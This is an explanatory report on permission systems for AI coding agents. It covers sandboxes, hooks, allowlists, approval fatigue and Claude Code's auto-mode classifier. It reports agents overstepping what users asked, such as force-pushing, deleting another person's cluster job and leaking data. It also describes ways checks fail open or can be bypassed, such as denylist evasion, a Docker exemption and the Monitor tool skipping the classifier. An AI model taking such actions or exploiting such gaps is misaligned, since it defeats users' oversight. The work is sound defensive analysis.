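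An agent can also sometimes retry an action that was refused. When the sandbox blocks a connection, Claude Code includes the site's name in the command's result, and the agent may then try to run the command again outside the sandbox. In the standard mode, the user has to approve this retry unless a permission rule approves it. For example, a user might allow every use of curl, a common download program, and rely on the sandbox to limit where it connects. The same rule would let curl run without the sandbox. Users can turn these retries off.

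### When the sandbox cannot start

By default, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if a component is missing or the operating system is unsupported. According to the earlier guide, it shows a warning first. The ordinary permission rules still apply, but nothing limits a command once it is running.

An administrator who wants the sandbox to fail closed has to change two settings, one to make Claude Code exit at startup if the sandbox is unavailable and another to turn off retries outside the sandbox. If only retries are turned off, a computer that lacks a component the sandbox needs will still run every command without a sandbox. The startup setting also prevents developers from using Claude Code directly on Windows, where the sandbox does not run, so they have to install a Linux environment first.

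Running without the sandbox is reasonable for someone who is only trying the feature. It is harder to justify for a user who relies on the sandbox, because a missing component remains a problem until somebody fixes it, as does a misspelled template name in Model Armor.

OpenAI's guide covers a related problem, in which Codex's sandbox cannot work because Codex is already running in a container, a packaged environment partly separate from the rest of the computer. OpenAI advises users to set up the container to provide the isolation and run Codex with its own sandbox off. But a malicious project could still steal anything in the container, including the credentials for Codex.

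### Why lists of forbidden commands are weak

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, used to let users list commands that the agent should not run automatically. Backslash Security, a security vendor, reports that simple changes to a command could bypass this denylist, and that Cursor removed the feature because of Backslash's findings. Users in the Cursor forum thread *Is Cursor Agent denylist not on settings UI now?* also report that the setting has disappeared, but they do not know why.

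A denylist of commands has the same weakness as a denylist of folders, because the same effect can be written in many ways. Commands are even harder to list because a command can start a script, and the command's text does not show what the script will do.

Users still miss the feature. The person who started the forum thread wanted the agent to list folders and search files freely but to ask before every deletion. Someone else replied that the agent could now delete project files without asking, even though Cursor indicated that the command was running in a sandbox. The sandbox may have been working as designed, since it limits where a command can write, and the deleted files were in a permitted folder.

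The limits also depend on what the user permits. In *Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous*, a user had opened the computer's root folder as the workspace, which gave the agent access to every file. The user also found that the "Command Allowlist" setting did not restrict commands in the workspace while the sandbox was in use. Cursor enforced that list only in an older mode that it labels "legacy".

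A denylist is more useful when combined with an allowlist. The agent has to ask before connecting to a site on neither list, including a dangerous one that an administrator forgot to forbid. Adding that site to the denylist prevents anyone from approving it by mistake. In Claude Code, a forbidden site stays blocked in every mode, including the one that bypasses permission checks.

Allowlists also work better than denylists when new features arrive. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes permission profiles, which are named sets of rules for file and network access. An administrator can list the profiles that staff may use, and Codex then denies all others, including any that OpenAI adds in later versions. With a denylist, staff could use each new profile until the administrator noticed and blocked it.

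### A policy language that denies by default

Some companies write the rules for their agents in a policy language. One is Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon, which has two kinds of rule, "permit" and "forbid". These two rules are for an invented build agent:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"builder",
  action == Action::"connect",
  resource in SiteGroup::"package-sites"
);

forbid (
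  principal,
  action == Action::"connect",
  resource == Site::"uploads.example"
);
```

The "permit" rule lets the build agent connect to any site in a group of software package sites. The "forbid" rule stops every agent from connecting to one upload site, even if someone later adds that site to the group. Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does. If the build agent tries to connect to a news site, neither rule matches, so Cedar denies the request.

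A typo in the agent's name in the "permit" rule stops the agent from downloading anything, so somebody will soon notice. If the typo is in the upload site's name in the "forbid" rule, Cedar still refuses connections to the site because no rule permits them. The error becomes dangerous only if someone later adds the site to the permitted group.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) criticises Cedar and similar tools for relying on stateless allowlists, which judge each request without considering what the agent did earlier. The paper's own system tracks where sensitive data has gone. It runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system, holds the command's network requests, and records which files the command reads and writes. It then translates this record into a few kinds of action, such as "copy" and "upload", and checks them against the policy. The changes become permanent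 only if the policy permits every action.

In one Tether example, a company labels its inventory file as sensitive and all other files as public. One rule allows uploads of public files and denies all other uploads. The agent uploads a harmless report, copies the inventory over the report, then runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second. It also allows the copy, because no rule mentions copying and Tether permits unlisted actions.

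This default-permit does little harm in the example because the copied data is still on the computer. The sensitive label moves with the data, and the upload rule applies when the agent tries to upload it. But the protection depends on the labels. A customer list that nobody labelled would count as public, so the agent could upload it. Labelling every unlisted file as sensitive would prevent this but would also block many harmless uploads.

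Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on two sets of coding tasks with a single policy, changing only which files started out as sensitive. Tether blocked every attack whose actions it could trace, but also 2.3 percent of harmless runs on one set and 5.0 percent on the other. These figures exclude attacks that broke no rule about data flow and runs that used services Tether cannot follow in detail, such as databases, although it can block all contact with those services.

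### The cost of maintaining an allowlist

Anthropic's earlier guide advises users to start with minimal permissions and add more as needed. Users therefore do most of the work at the beginning, when each new tool may need access to several sites. Answering "Yes, and don't ask again" saves time later, but the site stays allowed in future sessions even if the agent never needs it again.

In auto mode, where a classifier reviews the sites a command needs, Claude Code avoids this growth by opening an unlisted site for one command only. The user has no list to maintain, but the classifier must judge the same sites again next time.

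Some tools do not work in a sandbox even with the right permissions. Apache Magpie's *sandbox troubleshooting* gives the example of signing code changes, which developers do to prove who made them. Signing depends on a type of connection between programs on the same computer, which recent versions of Claude Code can block on Linux. The block takes effect before the sandbox checks its list of permitted folders, so signing still failed after the necessary folders were on the list. The command has to run outside the sandbox.

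Users can exempt such commands, but the exemptions need care. In Claude Code, an exemption for "docker" alone covers the command only when nothing follows it, which is rarely useful. An exemption for "docker" followed by anything covers everything the program can do, with the user's full access. Docker, a tool for running containers, can also take instructions from a file in the project. Anthropic warns that the agent could write such a file in the sandbox and then have Docker run it outside.

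Broad permissions for websites are risky too. Anthropic warns in its earlier guide that allowing a site such as github.com can give an agent a way to leak data. Many projects need GitHub, but anyone can open an account there, so an agent allowed to use the site could still send data to the wrong account.

OpenAI limits these drawbacks for its own staff with narrow rules. One lets Codex view proposed code changes on GitHub without approval, and another lets it inspect a Kubernetes cluster and read its logs. Both apply outside the sandbox, but neither covers commands that change anything. OpenAI recommends such rules and says they are often better than giving the agent broader access.

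OpenAI also records how often the network sandbox blocks a request or asks for approval, and uses these records to find settings that need adjusting. The records take the place of the complaints a blocked employee would make.

### When a hook crashes

An allowlist doesn't help if the program that enforces it stops working. In Claude Code's hooks, what happens next can depend on a convention about exit codes, the numbers that programs return when they end. An exit code of 0 means success, and any other number means failure, most often 1.

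Anthropic's *Hooks reference* gives these codes a different meaning. If a hook returns 2 before a tool call, Claude Code blocks the call. If it returns 1, Claude Code normally treats this as an error in the hook, shows a notice and lets the call continue to the ordinary permission checks. Claude Code handles a 1 the same way on most other events, such as when the user submits a prompt.

Suppose a developer writes a hook to block uploads of customer data and has it return exit code 1 when it finds some. Claude Code treats that code as a crash, so the upload can go ahead even though the hook detected the data. Anthropic warns developers about this and tells them to use exit code 2 for any hook that enforces a policy.

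The rule probably exists because many hooks do routine jobs, such as formatting a file after an edit or sending a notification. Programs often return 1 when they crash, so if that code blocked the action, a bug in a formatting script could stop the agent from working. Reserving 2 for deliberate refusals avoids this, but it also means that a security hook fails open unless its author changes the default.

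Since version 2.1.295, developers have been able to do this with a setting called onFailure. The table gives the results for a hook that runs a program before a tool call.

| What the hook does | Normal result | Result with onFailure set to "block" |
|---|---|---|
| Returns 0 and prints nothing | The call continues to the permission checks | The same |
| Returns 2 | Claude Code blocks the call | The same |
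| Returns 1 and prints nothing | The call continues, with an error notice | Claude Code blocks the call |
| Cannot start, for example because its file is missing | The call continues, with an error notice | Claude Code blocks the call |
| Runs out of time | The call continues | Claude Code blocks the call |
| Returns 0 but prints a malformed decision | The call continues, with an error notice | Claude Code blocks the call |
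| Returns 1 but prints a valid approval | The approval counts | Claude Code blocks the call |

The missing file is probably the easiest mistake to make, because a typo in the settings is enough to keep the hook from running. Anthropic suggests testing the strict setting by deliberately leaving the file out and asking the agent to run a harmless command, which Claude Code should block.

A hook that runs a program normally has a time limit of 600 seconds. If it hangs, it can hold up a call for ten minutes and then let it through, which combines the delay of default-deny with the risk of default-permit.

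The strict setting has no effect on hooks that run when the agent is about to finish. A block at that point makes the agent keep working, and the agent cannot repair a broken hook. If a crash counted as a block, the agent might never be able to stop.

On Windows, the default result of a failed hook can also depend on whether the user has installed Git Bash, a program that runs Unix-style commands and that many hooks need. Without Git Bash, a hook that fails before a tool call can block the call even if nobody has changed onFailure. If the user later installs it, the same failure lets the call through. A developer who wants a particular result should therefore choose it explicitly.

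Claude Code's protection for passwords has a similar default. On Linux, a user can have the sandbox replace a password in a file with a placeholder, so that commands can't read the real one. The user supplies a pattern to locate the password. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code normally leaves the file readable, because there may be no password in it. But the pattern could also be wrong, so Anthropic advises users who are unsure to block the file instead.

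### Missing checks in 40 agent systems

Anthropic documents these defaults, but in many agent programs the only way to find them is to read the code. Weng and colleagues did this for 496 places in 40 popular open-source systems where the code calls a language model and acts on the reply. The systems contain 13.4 million lines of code in total.

Reading the code reveals the checks that a program has, but not the ones it lacks. To find those, Weng and colleagues compared each program's checks with a list written without access to its code. They divided the work among four AI agents:

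1. One agent read the code around a model call and described what the call had to achieve, leaving out how the code did it.
2. Another saw only this description and listed the checks that the call needed.
3. Another saw only the code and listed the checks that it contained.
4. The last compared the two lists.

Weng and colleagues kept the agents separate because someone who reads the code first tends to overlook whatever its author overlooked. Human reviewers made 17,428 judgments about the agents' work and corrected the mistakes they found. The researchers acknowledge that other analysts might still have drawn up somewhat different lists of necessary checks.

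The programs fully met only 37 percent of the 2,699 requirements on the lists, which left 1,697 gaps. The code checked something both before and after 82 percent of calls, but only 5.3 percent of calls met every requirement. Programs often checked that a reply had the right format without checking that it made sense or that the proposed action was permitted.

The fail-open handling that Weng and colleagues found in 30 systems accounted for 146 of the gaps, or about 9 percent. It made up a much larger share of the clearest contradictions, appearing in 57 of the 130 cases where the code permitted behaviour that the requirement ruled out.

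STORM, a system that writes articles on a topic the user chooses, first prompts a model to judge whether the topic is appropriate and to start its answer with "Yes" or "No". If the call to the model produces an error, the code rejects the topic, so the check fails closed. If the call succeeds, the code rejects the topic only when the reply starts with "No". It approves the topic after any other reply, even "no" without a capital letter, which means the check fails open when the reply is unclear.

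In Gemini CLI, the flaw also disables other protections. Its optional policy enforcer turns its own failures into ordinary approvals, so those failures don't trigger the two guards that run after it. The guards could block the action if the enforcer passed on its errors.

Even a correct verdict has no effect if the program ignores it. In tests of Skyvern, a web-browsing agent, the policy engine denied a forbidden click every time, but the code that performed the clicks never read the denial.

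### How much harm fail-open handling did

Weng and colleagues judged only 23 of the 146 fail-open gaps to be exploitable. They first removed gaps that were harmless in practice, for example because a later check would stop the bad reply. They counted a remaining gap as exploitable if a bad reply could reach code that would act on it.

They then asked whether the missing check would have stopped or limited each attack. Where the program failed open, adding the check would have limited one attack and fully stopped none. The other 22 gaps were in code that an attacker could exploit, but they were not the reason the attacks worked.

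| Type of gap | Gaps found | Exploitable | Adding the check stops the attack | Adding the check limits the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-open handling | 146 | 23 | 0 | 1 |
| No check that the proposed action is on the program's list | 138 | 26 | 19 | 4 |
| A check that covers only some routes through the code | 101 | 30 | 0 | 23 |
| All types, including those not shown | 1,697 | 290 | 48 | 66 |

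Many programs give the model a list of tools to choose from but run any tool it names, even one that isn't on the list. These programs apply default-permit, although the list looks like an allowlist. In all five test runs of JARVIS, a general-purpose assistant, the model chose a tool outside its list. No attacker was involved. The model had made up names that happened to belong to real tools elsewhere in the program.

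These results suggest that developers should enforce their lists of permitted actions before they worry about crashes. But the results do not show that failing open is safe, because the study left out some of the situations in which it matters most. Weng and colleagues excluded any gap that appears only after a user changes the default settings. That rule would exclude Gemini CLI's enforcer, which users have to turn on, even though those who turn it on are relying on it. The study also considered only attackers who could influence what the model read. An attacker who could make the checking model time out would benefit more from a check that fails open.

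Most of the worst gaps took little work to fix. Weng and colleagues grouped the gaps that contributed to an attack into 60 underlying faults and triggered 38 of them in tests. They wrote a patch for each of these, ranging from 1 to 366 lines of code. Every patch stopped the original attack, and 23 closed the fault completely. The remaining 15 faults were harder to close, in some cases because the program would have had to judge what a reply meant, which a simple rule cannot do.

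## Do people who approve every action catch the dangerous ones?

People who have to approve every action seem to miss most of the rare dangerous ones, and many eventually stop reviewing actions at all. Requiring approval for every action looks like the strictest everyday form of default-deny. The program shows each command the agent proposes and doesn't run it until the user clicks "approve", so a forgotten rule or a crashed classifier can't let a command through. But the protection depends on whether the user reads each request and understands what the command would do.

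### One dangerous command among many ordinary ones

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode, in which a classifier reviews commands, would replace manual approval as Claude Code's default on individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change partly with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

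Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The vendor recorded each tester's answer, and Anthropic compared the answers with the classifier's verdicts on the same commands. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), and the classifier blocked 937 (89 percent).

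| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier could have blocked a command, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers refused only 5 percent of the commands that the classifier allowed, compared with 15 percent of those it blocked.

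The testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as their sessions went on, falling from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change. Approval fatigue would explain the testers' decline, but some of it may have occurred because testers who click without reading reach their fiftieth prompt sooner and so make up more of the later responses.

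However, fatigue cannot be the main explanation for the overall result, because testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands even early in a session. They may not have understood the commands, or they may have had no reason to care.

### Would people do better on their own machines?

Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was testing its own product and published the figures to justify a decision about it. Its article also leaves out how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier blocked. An overseer that blocked every command would have caught all the dangerous ones, so the catch rates alone do not show which overseer is better.

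It is also unclear how much the testers knew about shell commands, and someone who can't read a command may approve a dangerous one even when fully alert. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in the text. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), a post about the announcement, reproduces a chart whose caption calls them "paid developers".

The most serious weakness is that the testers had a task to finish and no code or customer data of their own to lose by approving an action. Earlier research on browser warnings suggests that this matters. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes a 2007 experiment in which 57 people met a security warning while logging in to a bank's website. Overall, 53 percent ignored it, compared with only 36 percent of those using their own passwords. In a later laboratory study, 46 percent of participants said they had ignored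 a warning because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to complete the task.

The 13.6 percent is therefore probably lower than the rate for developers working on their own projects. In the bank experiment, the share who heeded the warning was about a third higher among people using their own passwords than in the whole group. A similar increase would raise 13.6 percent to about 19 percent, still far below the classifier's 89 percent. This estimate is rough because a browser warning flags a possible problem, while a permission prompt usually just displays a command.

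People have done much better in two other tests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the user's instructions. The second test was a browser game in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, reports on about 409,000 decisions.

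| Test | How common bad actions were | What people knew | Share of bad actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | One per session | Someone was evaluating them, but not on what | 13.6% |
| Yan's group that approved every action | 7 of 18 actions | Which tasks the assistant was supposed to do | 59.6% |
| scalex.dev's game | About 34% of commands | Some commands were threats | About 66% |

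People caught more of the bad actions in tests where such actions were more common. Frequency may not be the cause, because the tests also differed in their participants and in the actions themselves. But someone who has just approved 50 harmless commands is plausibly less watchful than someone who sees a threat in every third one. Bad actions are rare in ordinary work with a coding agent, which makes it much closer to Anthropic's experiment than to the tests where they were common.

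About 35 percent of players in the game caught every threat, but only 21 percent did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players blocked a routine command for clearing out old build files 45 percent of the time. In real work, each safe command blocked would delay the agent, and enough of these delays would give the user a reason to stop checking.

### From "ask every time" to "never ask"

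Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93 percent. A high approval rate is not a fault in itself. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9 percent of them.

Claude can also present a plan for a whole task before starting work, and users reject 39 percent of these plans. They may reject a plan because they want a different approach, not because it is dangerous, but they evidently read it. A plan explains what the agent intends to do, whereas a permission prompt may contain only a command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, found that most approval prompts in real products show the raw command on a single line.

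In the browser game, the command that players missed most often was "npm run analyze", which runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". The script sent data to an outside server. Players approved the command 65 percent of the time, even though the game displayed the script's contents just above the prompt.

A user who tires of prompts can make the program ask less often. Suppose an agent runs a project's tests with a Python command dozens of times a day. The developer reads the first few requests, then starts approving them without reading, and finally tells the program to allow any command that begins with "python". That rule is broader than it looks, because a Python script can delete files, read passwords or upload data. The program still denies unlisted commands by default, but the agent can now do almost anything through Python.

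Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. It also found that 5 percent allowed any shell command and another 43 percent had almost equally broad rules allowing interpreters such as Python. These could be shares of all active users, in which case nearly everyone with a rule had one that permits almost anything, or shares of only the users with a rule, in which case about half did.

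Users can also turn the prompts off. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62 percent of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

OpenAI has seen the same behaviour with Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that some users respond to the prompts by switching to a mode with no sandbox. A "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with no restrictions.

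In Multics, a user who wanted more access often had to ask someone else for it. A developer can give a coding agent more access with one click, usually while waiting for it to continue, so a strict default gets loosened much faster than in Multics.

There is some evidence that such shortcuts lead to harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had set the agent to approve its actions automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files, with some reports involving both. But nobody can tell from these reports how much automatic approval raises the risk without knowing how many people use it safely.

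Users who turn off the prompts can still supervise the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users both auto-approved actions and interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach, but like other asynchronous checks, it usually comes too late to stop a single upload.

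### Standing rules that still say "ask"

Yan tested whether people would do better if they set rules in advance. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions later.

This group received about 11 prompts each instead of 18, but having fewer prompts did not make them stricter. They approved 67 percent of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40 percent in the group that was asked about every action. The assistant's task never required private information, yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" for it and only 10 chose "never". Those who chose "ask" then let the assistant read private messages 74 percent of the time.

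The comparison is flawed because the rule-writing group did not see prompts for actions that their rules had already settled, and Yan recruited some of its members after the random assignment had ended. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that fewer prompts will bring more careful answers. Yan concludes that "ask" is not a neutral compromise between allowing and forbidding. Its effect depends on how people answer, and in this group they usually said yes.

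### Careful developers also approve without looking

Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't always review its actions as closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the rest. The difference could easily be due to chance.

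Reviewing an agent's code can't replace reviewing its actions, because an action may leave no trace in the code. If an agent reads a password file and sends it to a stranger, the program it was writing may still have no flaws. Developers in the survey were more likely to name a misunderstood task (65 percent) than a risky or destructive command (34 percent) as a reason for stepping in.

Developers who knew about the risks were not more cautious either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who reported none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected diffs, which show the exact lines an agent has changed, were less likely to approve several kinds of sensitive action without close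 review. Diffs may give people something concrete to check, or cautious people may be more likely to read them.

Another survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), found that 48 percent of software practitioners believed they read permission requests carefully. About a third skimmed them, and 21 percent approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that checking everything defeated the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

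These are self-reports, and they may be too generous. Salerno and colleagues cite eye-tracking research on code review that found a gap between what reviewers said they would do and what they did. Still, 77 percent of their respondents reported checking requests more closely when the agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If that is true, reviewers look harder at requests that seem dangerous, and a harmful command with an innocent name is the most likely to get past them.

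### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. A model graded sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026, using only those from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. It rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant at least the equivalent of deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

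These users had real work to lose, so this evidence avoids the experiment's main weakness. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions, so the flagging could have created the gap. In the following invented example, the two modes are equally safe.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm, all flagged | 63 | 63 |
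| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The safety systems might flag more harmless sessions in auto mode because those sessions run longer and contain more commands that look suspicious. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to publish how many sessions there were in each mode and how many were flagged, or grade a random sample of sessions from each.

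The users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so those who used manual approval may have been doing riskier work. But longer sessions give an agent more chances to cause harm, which would make auto mode look worse. The gap appeared at every level of severity that Anthropic tested, but the same selection effects could be present at every level.

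Even if the gap is real, it is between auto mode and manual approval as people actually use it, possibly with broad rules that let many commands run unseen. That is the right comparison for choosing a product's default, but it does not show that auto mode is safer than a person who reads every request. Anthropic concedes in its earlier article that for such a person the classifier is "arguably a regression".

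### Why people heed some warnings

Browser makers faced a similar problem when they began asking users whether to continue to a suspicious website. In *Crying Wolf*, a laboratory study by Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009), 90 percent of people using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 ignored a warning that the browser could not verify their bank's website. The figure was 55 percent with the redesigned warning in Firefox 3.

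Akhawe and Felt then measured what people did outside the laboratory. They collected data on more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox users saw during normal browsing in 2013. The sample included only people who had agreed to share usage data, but they were making real decisions on their own computers.

| Warning | Ignored in Firefox | Ignored in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
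| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser cannot verify the site's certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of these six warnings, so users do not always click through. The first two kinds of warning were almost always correct. Certificate warnings often came from harmless mistakes by a site's owner, and ignoring them usually did no harm.

Repetition seems to have made this worse. Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, but Chrome showed the same warning at every visit. The most common error accounted for 56 percent of Chrome's certificate warnings, and users ignored it 82 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for expired certificates. They also dismissed it faster. Psychologists call this decline in response to a repeated signal habituation. Chrome also did not let users ignore certificate warnings for some important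 sites, which Akhawe and Felt estimated could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers.

Making a warning harder to dismiss did not help much. Firefox required three clicks to get past a certificate warning, but 84 percent of the people who made the first two also made the third. Technical skill did not seem to help either. Linux users, who tend to be more technical, ignored 35 percent of Firefox's warnings about fake sites, while Windows users ignored 9 percent.

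A coding agent's permission prompts are more like Chrome's certificate warnings than the warnings about malicious software. The prompts appear often, look alike, and are almost always harmless to approve. The browser research suggests that agents should ask much less often, and mainly when something is probably wrong.

A sandbox does part of this by letting harmless commands run without a prompt. In an example from OpenAI's internal use, Trębacz and colleagues report that 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the sandbox, leaving 720 for a person to approve. When an automatic reviewer took over those 720, it asked the user about only three. A user has time to read three questions, but has to trust the automatic reviewer with the other 717 actions.

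## What do automatic approvers do when they are unsure or unavailable?

The automatic approvers in Claude Code and Codex tend to block an action when they are unsure, and the action normally does not run if they fail to give a verdict. The agent receives the refusal and can try something else, and the program interrupts the user only if the refusals continue. This avoids the serious disruption of stopping the work at every block.

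### How auto mode sorts actions

In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier reviews only some of the agent's actions. In March 2026, Anthropic described three steps:

1. Claude Code allows tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. It also allows anything that one of the user's narrow permission rules covers.
2. It lets the agent edit files in the project folder, because the user can review those edits through version control.
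3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The first two steps cover actions that do little harm or are easy to reverse, so reviewing them would not be worth the time. But reading a file can sometimes do harm. Claude Code now prompts the user the first time the agent tries to read a file outside the working folders. In unattended runs, it skips the prompt and allows the read by default.

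The classifier has a denylist and an allowlist. The denylist has more than twenty rules against actions such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, turning off logging, or running code from an unknown source. The allowlist names the places the user trusts. According to Anthropic, it starts with only the working folder and the online copies of its repository, so the classifier treats a company's own storage as external until someone adds it.

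The classifier decides in two stages. The first stage gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. The action runs unless this stage flags it, in which case the second stage reviews the same material and reasons before it answers. Only the second stage can block the action.

### What the second opinion costs

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The second set consisted of real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went further than the user wanted.

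| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Harmful actions missed, among 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Harmful actions missed, among 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The first stage applies default-deny to doubtful cases, but Claude Code blocks an action only if the second stage also flags it. The second stage cleared about 95 percent of the harmless actions that the first had flagged, but also about 11 percent of the overeager ones.

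With the invented costs used earlier ($50,000 for a harmful action and $2 for blocking a harmless one), this trade saves money only if fewer than about 1 in 32,000 actions are overeager. But that calculation assumes users will tolerate any number of blocks. Without the second stage, the classifier would block about one harmless call in 12, and many users would probably switch to the mode that bypasses permission checks.

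The 17 percent figure is imprecise because it represents only about nine missed actions out of 52. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The 52 were all actions that an employee had refused or that somebody flagged afterwards, so the set leaves out any harmful actions that nobody noticed.

Later results were better, though on different tests. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Its miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12 percent to 7 percent after a round of testing and improvement with Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Anthropic cautions that the 7 percent figure is not the miss rate on real traffic.

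Auto mode misses 17 percent of overeager actions, but it is still a large improvement for someone who had turned off all checks. Anthropic does not consider it a replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

### What counts as the user's permission

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change). The agent might then force-push, overwriting the shared repository's history, even though the user asked only for a cleanup.

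Anthropic's classifier is supposed to treat everything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, because an overeager action nearly always has some connection to the user's goal. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told the agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job could have belonged to someone else. A classifier that allowed any action related to the request would have allowed this deletion.

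Claude Code leaves the agent's own explanations out of the requests it sends to the classifier, so the agent cannot persuade the classifier that the user "implicitly approved" something. Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls, but the classifier then did worse on the overeager actions. Sending only the tool calls, without the user's messages, produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

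An approval has to be specific. According to Anthropic, telling the agent "you can force-push" does not lift the block, because it doesn't name the branch. An approval also normally covers only one action. For some actions, including sending private data outside the company, no approval in the conversation is enough. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Users can also forbid actions in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent concludes that the reason for it no longer applies. But the classifier finds the restriction by rereading the conversation, and Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space. Shortening can remove the restriction, which could let the push go ahead, or remove an approval, which would cause an unnecessary block. Anthropic advises users who need a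 guarantee to write a permission rule that denies the action.

A mistake in the settings can also turn a default-deny into a default-permit. A user's own list of absolute prohibitions replaces the built-in list unless it includes the entry "$defaults". Someone who adds one prohibition and forgets that entry removes the built-in rule against leaking data.

The same reasoning about permission applies when one agent gives work to another. The second agent receives its instructions as if from a user, so a classifier that read only that exchange would find everything authorized. Claude Code therefore has the classifier review the task before the second agent starts, while it can still compare the task with the real user's request.

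### Why auto mode suspends broad permission rules

Permission rules take effect before the classifier reviews anything, so a broad rule, such as one that allows every command beginning with "python", would let those commands run without the classifier's review. When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends these broad rules, including those that allow every shell command or any script run through a package manager. It restores them when the user leaves that mode.

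Claude Code's auto mode turns off allow rules that are on a list of overly broad rules, and Anthropic admits that any such list will be incomplete. Because the list is a denylist, a dangerous rule that nobody thought to include stays in force. This happened with Monitor, a tool that runs shell commands in the background. Until version 2.1.236, a rule allowing Monitor stayed active in auto mode, so commands that the agent ran through Monitor skipped the classifier.

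Narrow rules, such as one that allows "npm test", remain active and can still let through a harmful option that the rule's author did not expect. A user worried about this can suspend every rule that allows shell commands, but then even routine tests have to wait for the classifier.

### What happens after a block

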